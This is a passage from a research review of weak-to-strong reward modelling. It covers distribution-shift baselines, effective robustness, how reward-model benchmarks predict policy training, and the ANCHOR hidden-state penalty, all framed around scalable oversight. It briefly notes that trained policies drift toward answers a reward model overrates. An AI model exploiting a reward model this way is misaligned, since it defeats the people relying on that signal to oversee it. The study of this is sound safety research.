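| HH-RLHF | 72.2 | 61.9 | 58.1 |
| Skywork | 74.0 | 92.6 | 82.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.1 | 71.7 | 81.1 |

On Skywork, the HH-RLHF model scored 18.6 points lower than the model trained on Skywork. The raw drop doesn't show this gap, because the HH-RLHF model scored higher on Skywork than on its own test set. Of the 24 gold transfers in Le and colleagues' results, seven had higher accuracy on the new dataset than on the original, but three of those seven still scored below the target-gold model.

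The raw drop and the gold-transfer loss have the same mean if every dataset is used as a source as often as it is used as a target, because the in-domain differences cancel out. In Le and colleagues' results, both average 5.22 points, but the raw drop ranges from −20.5 to 24.4 points and the gold-transfer loss from −7.3 to 13.9. The in-domain differences don't cancel out in a study that trains on one dataset and tests on a few hard ones.

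### How WILDS chose its baselines

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) faced the same choice in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications. They argue that in-distribution performance should be measured on the test distribution whenever possible, because otherwise the comparison changes both the model's training and the difficulty of the test.

Their wheat dataset, in which the task is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, shows how much this matters. A model trained on European fields found them with 77.1% accuracy in new European photographs and 51.2% in photographs from North America and Australia, a drop of 25.9 points. But the heads are harder to pick out in densely planted fields, and planting density varies by region.

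To control for this, the researchers replaced some of the European training photographs with half of the North American and Australian ones, keeping the training set the same size, and tested on the other half. The model trained on the mixture scored 63.3%, and the model trained only on European photographs scored 49.6%. The drop due to training only on European fields was therefore 13.7 points, about half the first estimate.

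Koh and colleagues call this a mixed-to-test comparison and used it for four of the ten datasets. The purest baseline would train only on the target distribution, as the target-gold model does. Koh and colleagues never used that baseline because a fair version needs as many labelled target examples as source examples. Le and colleagues had enough labels to train target-gold models, but their datasets differ greatly in size. A target-gold model trained on little data is a weak baseline, which makes the gold-transfer loss look smaller.

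For three WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues relied on the raw drop. One of these has hundreds of camera traps and another has thousands of code repositories, split at random between training and testing, so neither side should be harder. We can't assume that six preference datasets with different annotators and prompts are equally hard.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares four datasets at equal size, using 10,000 pairs from each to train a separate scoring layer on a frozen Llama model. It tests every version on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a separate reward model. Accuracy still varied by dataset, and the size of the score margins didn't fully explain the differences. How well a dataset's comparisons connect to the test distribution explained some of the remaining variation.

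A mixed-to-test comparison could help show whether the gold-transfer loss comes from what HelpSteer3 fails to teach or from a conflict between the annotators, which neither Le and colleagues' results nor this experiment can show. If a strong model trained on a mixture of HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful scored about as well on each dataset as a model trained on that dataset alone, the two sets of labels would be compatible enough for one model to learn both, and the loss would reflect what HelpSteer3 fails to teach. If the mixed model did badly on one of them, a conflict between the annotators would be a better explanation. The test isn't conclusive, because a model could recognise each dataset by the length of its prompts and apply a separate rule to each.

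*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance more finely, into the parts caused by harder examples of familiar kinds, by a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and by examples unlike those in training. In preference data, the changed relationship would be a change in labelling policy.

### Reward modelling or scalable oversight?

Most of the measured loss comes from reward modelling in general rather than from weak labels. A student's low score on a new dataset doesn't show that weak supervision is brittle, because a model trained on gold labels usually scores nearly as low. To show brittleness, the loss from weak labels would have to be clearly larger on the target dataset than on the source, and the naive students' averages don't show this.

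For naive students, replacing every weak label with a gold one would have closed 1.15 points of a 6.37-point gap, so choosing a different source of preference data may help more. *WorldPM* (2025) compares models trained on preference data from several public forums and finds that those trained on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, do much better than the others on general tests of human preference. Even training on its mathematics board alone produced a good general model, so a large gold-transfer loss isn't inevitable.

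The gold-transfer loss is still relevant to scalable oversight. If people label only the behaviour they can judge, an oversight scheme could fail because the labels cover the wrong data, even if every label is good. The gold-transfer loss measures this problem.

Weak labels could cause a much larger loss if the teacher were much weaker than the student. Suppose a source-gold model were 20 points better than the teacher, and the student recovered only 10% of that gap, as Burns and colleagues typically found for reward models. The weak-label loss would then be 18 points before any change of dataset. The one-fifth share was measured with teachers that were almost as good as the models they taught, so we can't assume it holds when people supervise a system far more capable than themselves.

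## What does a reward model's accuracy on familiar data predict?

Accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data very well for many image classifiers. For the weak-to-strong students that Le and colleagues trained, it only weakly predicts which method will do best on an unseen dataset. Reward-model benchmarks predict fairly well how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but they predict much less reliably how good a language model becomes when developers train it with that reward model.

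### Accuracy on the line

In theory, two models with the same accuracy on a source dataset can differ greatly on a target dataset. The standard results only limit the gap between a model's two accuracies by some measure of the distance between the datasets, and this limit is usually loose. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in practice by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotting each model's accuracy on its source dataset against its accuracy on a shifted one.

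The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. Across 1,060 models, accuracy on the first explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the second. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Both figures use a transformed scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Training a model for longer, giving it more data or changing its size moved it along the line. A matched test therefore ranked the models almost perfectly, though it could overstate their accuracy on the new data by a lot.

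Accuracy on familiar data sometimes predicts accuracy on new data poorly. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the relation between the two accuracies. On animal photographs from new camera traps, accuracy on familiar traps explained 88% of the variation in accuracy for models pretrained on other images, but only 54% for models trained from scratch.

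Higher accuracy on familiar data can accompany lower accuracy on new data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this by simulating a classifier that can use either an object's shape or its colour. The colour matches the correct label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in the shifted test. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary classifier relies more on colour, its training accuracy climbs towards 99%, and its shifted accuracy falls to 14%. A classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. At $p=0.98$, choosing the classifier with the higher accuracy on familiar data would therefore mean choosing the one that is usually wrong on the shifted test.

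Reward models can have the same problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) finds that reward models that judge answers about images learn shortcuts from the text alone. These shortcuts work well on matched tests but poorly on other datasets. A training method that discourages them raised average accuracy across six transfers from 68.1% to 78.5%.

Shortcuts also make more elaborate forecasts unreliable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests algorithms that try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The algorithms failed on datasets in which some attribute was strongly correlated with the category. When the researchers looked at one category at a time, which removes that correlation, the forecasts' average rank correlation with the true accuracies was between 0.64 and 0.79.

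### Effective robustness

If accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data, a high score on new data may only mean that a model is better overall. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that earlier work comparing how fine-tuned language models rank on several shifted test sets did not control for the models' accuracy on familiar data.

Effective robustness is a measure that does. It is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy we would expect from its source accuracy. The expectation comes from a line fitted to a set of baseline models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the line as

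$$
\operatorname{logit}(\hat A_{\text{target}})=w\,\operatorname{logit}(A_{\text{source}})+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a},
$$

and effective robustness is then $A_{\text{target}}-\hat A_{\text{target}}$.

Suppose the baselines give $w=0.9$ and $b=-0.4$. A model with 80% source accuracy has a logit of 1.39, so the line predicts a target logit of 0.85, or 70%. If the model actually scores 74%, its effective robustness is +4 points. A second model with 90% source accuracy should reach about 83% on the target. If it scores 80%, its effective robustness is −3 points, although it is more accurate than the first model on both datasets. A developer would probably prefer the second model, but a researcher looking for a method that improves transfer should study the first.

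The fit needs many baselines, but for each source dataset and model family, Le and colleagues published only two models trained on gold labels, the teacher and the source-gold model. A line through those two points gives absurd answers. For Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, it predicts a score of 34% for the SEAM student, which is well below chance and would give the student 29 points of effective robustness. For the Qwen models, the line slopes downwards because the source-gold model did worse than the teacher on Anthropic Helpful. This would imply that getting better at HelpSteer3 makes a model worse at Anthropic Helpful, but the slope is based on only two models about a point apart.

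Shi and colleagues got a wide spread of baselines by training on random subsets of each dataset. A researcher could do the same with preference data, using gold labels and several model sizes.

Comparing models trained on different data requires more than one source test set. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The target was a newer version of ImageNet's test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when source accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a source test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low target accuracy that the model can easily exceed.

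The same thing could easily happen with preference data. On Anthropic Helpful, the Llama source-gold model trained on UltraFeedback scored 64.67% and the one trained on HelpSteer3 scored 60.98%. If HelpSteer3 is the source test set, the UltraFeedback model looks remarkably robust, because it scored lower there (71.26% against 79.34%) but higher on Anthropic Helpful. But the UltraFeedback model also scored higher on UltraFeedback's own test set (77.31% against 73.50%), so its lead on Anthropic Helpful is not surprising.

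Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict target accuracy from both source accuracies at once:

$$
\operatorname{logit}(\hat A_{\text{target}})=w_1\operatorname{logit}(A_1)+w_2\operatorname{logit}(A_2)+b.
$$

In a comparison of 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of +3.91 points on CIFAR-10.2 when CIFAR-10 was the only source test set. The average fell to +0.56 when the formula included both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, so most of the apparent robustness had come from the choice of source test set.

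### Do the same methods win at home and away?

Le and colleagues' results include too few baselines to calculate effective robustness, but we can still check whether the methods that do better on the source dataset also do better on the target. Each transfer has four kinds of student, which gives six pairwise comparisons. When Llama models are trained on HelpSteer3, the ranking on HelpSteer3 from best to worst is ANCHOR, naive, confidence-based, SEAM. On Anthropic Helpful it is SEAM, ANCHOR, confidence-based, naive. ANCHOR beats the naive and confidence-based students on both datasets, but the winner changes in the other four comparisons.

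The table shows the number of such agreements across all 24 transfers, excluding two comparisons in which the students tied on familiar data. Random guessing would agree about 50% of the time.

| Model family | All four methods | Without SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54 of 72 (75%) | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| Qwen | 34 of 70 (49%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| Both | 88 of 142 (62%) | 46 of 70 (66%) |

The order at home was a useful guide for Llama students and no guide at all for Qwen students. In six transfers the four methods finished in exactly the same order on both datasets, when chance would produce about one. In two others, both with Qwen, the order reversed completely. (Using the gains that Le and colleagues list for ANCHOR, instead of their accuracies, would change three comparisons and raise the total to 90 of 141.)

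Leaving out SEAM, which gives up source accuracy and sometimes gains on the target, raises the low agreement only a little. Most of the remaining agreement comes from ANCHOR, which beat or tied the naive and confidence-based students on every source dataset and beat them on most targets too. Between the naive and confidence-based students, the one that did better on the source also did better on the target in 13 of 24 transfers, about what we would expect from guessing.

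This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for image classifiers. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from very poor to excellent, and a line can fit such a range almost perfectly without predicting which of two models a point apart will do better on new data. The naive and confidence-based students differed by a median of only 0.8 points on familiar data. Accuracy on familiar data might still predict transfer well across reward models of very different quality.

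Four methods are also too few for a firm conclusion. The six comparisons in a transfer aren't independent, since one weak student can determine the result of three of them. Each ranking on the source data counts twice because every source has two targets. The difference between Llama and Qwen could disappear if a dozen more methods were tested.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers train reward models in order to use them, so accuracy on any dataset is only a stand-in for what they want. The simplest use is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The table sets the results of the best-of-4 test described earlier (chance is 25%) beside the accuracy of the same Llama students, all trained on HelpSteer3:

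| Student | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs (%) | Best of four on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 75.74 | 69.58 | 45.17 |
| Confidence-based | 71.91 | 70.53 | 47.09 |
| ANCHOR | 77.60 | 72.14 | 48.86 |

Source accuracy ranks the naive student above the confidence-based one, which is the wrong order for this use. Accuracy on pairs from the target dataset ranks all three correctly. It also correctly ranks students trained on Anthropic Helpful and those trained on UltraFeedback itself.

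Target accuracy is less dependable for comparing students trained on different source data. The naive student trained on Anthropic Helpful was slightly more accurate on UltraFeedback pairs than the one trained on HelpSteer3 (70.31% against 69.58%), but it picked the best answer slightly less often (44.18% against 45.17%). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A much larger test supports the same conclusion. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. In most of it, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones. The researchers then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The models' results on this task had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

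That is good evidence that accuracy on one set of prompts can predict usefulness on another, because the researchers checked that their prompts didn't overlap with common tests of language models. But the reward models varied widely in quality, so the more accurate of two similar models won't necessarily choose better answers.

### Training a language model

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers that a language model (the policy) writes during training, and the policy changes to score higher. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, the eight-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, with 17 different reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, and measured the policy's average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before PPO.

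| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Score when picking the best of 16 answers | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From a different starting model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
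| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at picking among finished answers, but they barely improved the policy. The highest-scoring one raised the policy's score by 0.4 points. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points, while the trained policies' scores varied by only 1.2.

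Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's final score is about +0.72. Without the three deliberately bad models, it is about −0.72. Neither figure applies to reward models in general. The positive correlation mostly shows that a benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, while the negative one reflects Malik and colleagues' choice to include high-scoring models that didn't match the policy. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers should copy the recipe of a leading reward model rather than use the model itself.

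It is less clear why the mismatch does so much harm. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, but they didn't show that this caused the poor results. The spread of the scores may also matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which they cite, found that both a reward model's accuracy and the variance in its scores for the policy's answers affect training. A reward model that ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly the same score leaves the policy little to learn from.

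*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even weaker relation for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks; on HelpSteer3, they scored 74.1% and 74.7%. Lai and colleagues used each model to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy improved when trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, although the reward kept rising in both cases.

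They suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, it might prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a bad presentation because the reply uses bullet points. To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasoning with a reference explanation. They call a correct choice with unsound reasoning spurious, and define a stricter score:

$$
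\text{fidelity score}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{spurious share of correct choices}).
$$

On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices were spurious, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, which reduced their fidelity scores to 30.6% and 44.5%. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark), while the fidelity score correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96).

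These figures probably make accuracy look worse than it is. They appear to rest on about seven reward models, and a correlation of 0.37 across seven points is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.9. Lai and colleagues list final averages for six of the trained policies, all except the one that collapsed. Over those six, the correlation is between 0.65 and 0.81 for accuracy and between 0.81 and 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still does better, but most of the contrast seems to come from RRM-32B. One failure like that is reason enough not to trust accuracy alone, but we can't estimate from it how often such failures happen.

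The fidelity score is also no use for the students discussed so far, which output a number and give no reasons.

### Trained policies in a new domain

The studies above test whether a score predicts a policy's quality on general benchmarks. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, test whether a policy that does well in the domain of its preference data also does well in another. Their main comparison had no weak teacher. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on people's preferences between such summaries. They used GPT-5-nano to compare the model's summaries with human-written references, for both Reddit posts and news articles.

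| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit posts (%) | Win rate on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| Then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 |
| Then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 |

Unlike DPO, PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that use a separate reward model. On familiar data, DPO beat PPO by more than 45 points. On news articles, the three methods scored within two points of each other, and their ranking was reversed. Preference training added 22 to 24 points on news articles with all three methods, but its effect on Reddit posts ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 15, depending on the method.

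DPO's fall of 32 points overstates how badly it transferred, because the news comparisons were much harder to win even before any of this training, when Llama won 44.97% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 15.96% on news articles. PPO's better result on news may not be a sign of robustness, because Karouzos and colleagues attribute it partly to unstable training that made the model forget what it had learned about Reddit. The safest conclusion is that the win rate on Reddit posts did not help in choosing among these three methods for news.

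In another test, the researchers trained models on answers from a forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. The win rates hardly changed, which looked like successful transfer, but the models often answered cooking questions like engineers. When the researchers told the judge to penalise this, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.45% to 57.62%.

A third test shows how much the reward model's training data can matter. With a reward model trained on comparisons about cybercrime, GRPO produced a Llama policy that gave safe answers to 43.9% of cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of prompts about violence. The researchers then had a larger model answer the violence prompts and made new pairs with its answers marked as preferred. With this data in both stages of training, the figures rose to 99.8% and 95.6%. Since the cybercrime figure also rose, much of the improvement must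 come from the larger model's answers and not just from the data about violence. Using a larger model this way is also the reverse of scalable oversight, where no stronger model is available to write the preferred answers.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies covers the case that matters most for weak-to-strong learning. In that case, a student trained on weak labels from one dataset serves as the reward model for a policy that answers prompts from another, and the answers are judged by the second dataset's standards. Le and colleagues stopped at best-of-4 and left policy training to future work. SEAM trained policies with its students but didn't test whether the students' accuracy on new data predicted the outcome. RAVEN trained policies directly on weak labels in its preference experiments, so it had no separate reward model to measure.

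Best-of-4 results can't show how well a student would train a policy, because the four answers already exist when the student scores them. A policy in training keeps producing new answers, and it moves towards whatever the student scores highly, including answers that the student overrates. A weak-to-strong student that chooses well among UltraFeedback's candidates could still train a policy badly, as the three reward models that chose best did in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

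## Does weak supervision damage what the strong model already knew?

Fine-tuning can damage what a strong model already knew, and limiting how much it changes the model internally sometimes improves transfer. But no experiment has yet shown that weak labels cause more of this damage than gold labels.

Le and colleagues suspect that weak supervision is part of the cause. A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state, and revises the list at every layer. They hypothesize that the pretrained strong model's hidden states already contain much of what it needs to judge many kinds of answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels from one dataset would then shift those states towards features of that dataset and make the model worse at judging anything else.

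*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two language model families. Only students built from later checkpoints beat their teachers. This shows that a student needs its pretrained knowledge, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning destroys that knowledge.

### An older finding about fine-tuning

The idea that training can damage what a model already knew comes from research on image models. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task: linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, and full fine-tuning, which changes the whole model. Over ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less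 accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%).

This can happen even in a very small model. Suppose the right output is always $x_1+x_2$, and the pretrained model has a single feature, $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, which the final layer multiplies by a weight. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero. Linear probing learns a weight of 2, which gives the right output for every input. Fine-tuning starts the weight at zero and adjusts it together with the feature. It ends with a feature of about $1.06x_1+0.5x_2$ and a weight of about 0.94, so the model predicts $x_1+0.47x_2$. This fits the training data perfectly but gives $x_2$ less than half the correct weight, so the model is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero. The error arises because training changes only the feature's $x_1$ coefficient, and the final layer's weight adjusts to fit that new coefficient.

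Early stopping didn't solve the problem, because the fine-tuned models never matched linear probing on shifted data during training. Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model worked better, beating ordinary fine-tuning by ten points on shifted data and one point on familiar data. Fine-tuning did no harm when the pretrained features were poor or the two datasets were very similar.

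All of this happened with correct labels. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in reward models trained on ordinary preference labels, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They compared a fine-tuned model of two billion parameters with a frozen one, where only a small scoring network on top was trained. For unfamiliar data, they used HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

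| Training pairs | Familiar data, frozen (%) | Familiar data, fine-tuned (%) | Unfamiliar data, frozen (%) | Unfamiliar data, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning improved results on familiar data, worsened them on HHH-Alignment, and made no difference on another unfamiliar test. With more data, it improved results on all of them. The students trained on HelpSteer3 had 8,854 pairs, so fine-tuning might have caused similar damage whatever the quality of their labels.

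Wrong labels may still do harm. When Yang and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs, ordinary reward models became easier for a policy to exploit. But a weak teacher's errors are partly systematic, unlike these random flips.

### How ANCHOR works

ANCHOR tries to prevent the damage by penalising changes in the hidden states themselves. It adds four steps to naive training:

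1. Make a copy of the pretrained strong model and freeze it.
2. Run both answers in each training pair through the student and the frozen copy, and record the last layer's hidden states.
3. For each answer, compute the squared distance between the two sets of hidden states. Count only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt.
4. Multiply the distances by a small weight and add them to the usual loss.

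If an answer $y$ has $n$ tokens, each hidden state has $d$ numbers, and $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the student's and the frozen copy's hidden states for token $t$, the distance is

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\|h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\|^2,$$

and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft labels}}+\lambda\,\big[D(x,y^a)+D(x,y^b)\big],\qquad \lambda=0.0001.$$

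The first term rewards the student for matching the teacher, and the second rewards it for staying close to the pretrained model. Training takes about 14% longer. The developer discards the frozen copy after training, so the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

With a weight this small, the penalty matters only if the hidden states change a lot. If every number in them changed by 1, the penalty for a pair would be 0.0002, while the loss from the soft labels is usually several tenths. The same weight can also restrain one model much more than another, because the scale of hidden states varies between models. Le and colleagues chose 0.0001 using Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, then kept it for every dataset and for Qwen. Keeping one value avoids tuning the method for each test, but 0.0001 was the smallest of the three values they tried, so the best value could be smaller.

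### What changed inside the models

ANCHOR students had the best average gains of the four methods on both familiar and new data. Le and colleagues examined whether smaller changes in the hidden states could explain this by comparing students trained on HelpSteer3 with the original Llama model, layer by layer, using two measures of similarity.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of one model's features that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that CCA can't measure similarity meaningfully when the representations have more dimensions than there are data points, because some choice of weights will then make almost any two representations correlate. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and HelpSteer3's test set has 1,830 answers,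 so a comparison with one hidden state per answer would need to reduce the dimensions first.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the alternative that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, compares relationships between inputs. For each model, it builds a table of how similar every answer's representation is to every other answer's. After centring the two tables, $K$ and $L$, it measures how well they agree:

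$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling a model's whole representation doesn't change it. If both models represent two recipes as alike and a poem as different, that counts as agreement under CKA, even if the underlying numbers have changed.

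By both measures, the students differed most from the original model in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR students generally differed less than naive ones. The smaller difference mostly confirms that the penalty works, since ANCHOR trains the student to stay close to the original. But the best student wasn't the closest one. A penalty weight of 0.01 kept the hidden states closer to the original than 0.0001 did, but gave lower accuracy on all three helpfulness datasets.

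Le and colleagues conclude that a student should change, but not too much. This is plausible but hard to test without specifying a limit in advance.

### What a linear probe can recover

Similarity to the original model doesn't show whether a student kept the information it needs. To test this, Le and colleagues froze each student's representations and trained a linear probe on them using HelpSteer3's gold labels. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which here predicts preferences from a weighted sum of the values in the representation. The table compares the probe's results with the students' own scores.

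| Test dataset | Naive, probe (%) | ANCHOR, probe (%) | Naive, own scores (%) | ANCHOR, own scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.07 | 75.19 | 75.74 | 77.60 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.06 | 59.95 | 54.42 | 61.15 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.33 | 70.25 | 68.69 | 71.82 |

The probe did better on ANCHOR's representations in every case. The lead on UltraFeedback is only about sixteen of 1,728 pairs and could be chance, but the leads of four to five points on the other two datasets are harder to dismiss as chance.

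The probe also seems to miss a lot of information. On HelpSteer3, the naive student's scores were 4.67 points more accurate than the probe's, although the student had learned from weak labels and the probe from gold ones. Perhaps the probe overfitted its training data. Low probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

Training the same probe on the original Llama model would help show whether weak supervision caused damage. Without that score, we know that ANCHOR's representations are better than the naive student's, but not that the naive student lost anything. If the original model also scored 55% on Anthropic Helpful, the probe would show no loss in the naive student, and ANCHOR would have learned more.

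The other is to train a probe on the naive student's representations, using gold labels from Anthropic Helpful. If the probe scored 70%, the representations would still contain the information needed for Anthropic Helpful, and the problem would be how the student turns that information into a score. Developers could then repair the student by training a new final layer on some target labels.

### Do simpler restraints work as well?

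If too much change is the problem, other ways of limiting change should help too. Le and colleagues tried four:

- Weight interpolation, which shrinks the changes that training made to the student's weights, here to 75% of their full size.
- Early stopping, based on accuracy on held-out source data.
- Smaller adapters, which halve the rank of the trainable LoRA matrices from 16 to 8.
- L2-SP, which penalises the distance between the student's weights and the pretrained weights, where ANCHOR penalises the distance between hidden states.

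The table shows gains over the teacher, in points, after training on HelpSteer3. They didn't test L2-SP with Qwen.

| Student | Llama, HelpSteer3 | Llama, Anthropic Helpful | Llama, UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.71 | +1.46 | +4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| Interpolation | +1.38 | +4.12 | +5.32 | −6.23 | −4.00 | −0.12 |
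| Early stopping | +2.47 | +3.80 | +6.26 | −3.84 | −3.17 | −0.58 |
| Smaller adapters | +1.49 | +2.86 | +6.14 | −3.73 | −3.72 | −3.29 |
| L2-SP | +2.69 | +4.16 | +9.03 | – | – | – |
| ANCHOR | +3.57 | +8.19 | +7.93 | +0.33 | −2.61 | +4.69 |

The Llama results fit the hypothesis well. Every restraint improved transfer to both new datasets, and ANCHOR had the highest average over the two. One L2-SP setting beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, but only by 1.1 points, or about nineteen test pairs. The other L2-SP settings did worse than that one on UltraFeedback but better on Anthropic Helpful, where they gained up to 6.16 points.

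Limiting change does not reliably help in itself. For Qwen models, interpolation, early stopping and smaller adapters each did worse than naive training on all three datasets. Interpolation also did worse for Llama models trained on RAIL. ANCHOR's success on two of the three Qwen tests may therefore have some other cause.

Interpolation is a poor test of the hypothesis in any case. When Le and colleagues kept only a quarter of the Llama student's changes, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell to about 52%, close to guessing. A likely reason is that the layer that produces the score has no pretrained version to return to. It was trained on the changed hidden states, so it fails when interpolation moves them back toward their original values.

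The comparison lacks an obvious control, which is to train the final layer before the rest, as Kumar and colleagues did to fix their image models. This takes no more compute than the methods in the table. If it worked as well as ANCHOR, the problem would probably come from starting with an untrained final layer and have little to do with the source of the labels.

### A transfer that anchoring makes worse

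The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The table gives accuracy on Anthropic Helpful.

| Penalty weight | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive) | 54.42 | 59.39 |
| 0.0001 | 61.15 | 56.82 |
| 0.01 | 58.21 | 54.31 |

Anchoring the student to the pretrained model helped Llama at both penalty strengths but hurt Qwen, and the stronger penalty hurt Qwen more. Moving the penalty to the middle layers didn't help either, with an accuracy of 55.43%. The naive Qwen student, which had no penalty, did best, but it should have done worst if drift from the pretrained model were causing the harm.

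Le and colleagues take this failure to mean that preserving representations can't remove every mismatch between two datasets. That must be true, but the same two datasets gave the opposite result with Llama, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. They also acknowledge that their experiments don't show that drift is the only cause of poor transfer.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of weak labels from that of fine-tuning in general. The cleanest test would be to train a source-gold model with the ANCHOR penalty. If the penalty improved that model's transfer as much as the student's, anchoring would be a useful technique for reward modelling, but its benefits would be little evidence about weak supervision. Without such a model, we can't tell from ANCHOR's weak-label loss of 0.23 points whether weak labels have an effect distinct from that of fine-tuning.

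### A theory that predicts the opposite

Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that weak-to-strong training can preserve knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning destroys. Their strong model is a small reward model with a separate group of neurons for each task, and the teacher knows only one of the tasks. In a simulation with two related tasks, weak-to-strong training kept the other task's neurons almost perfectly aligned with their original feature. Ordinary fine-tuning turned those neurons towards the taught task's feature, until their alignment with it was about 0.8.

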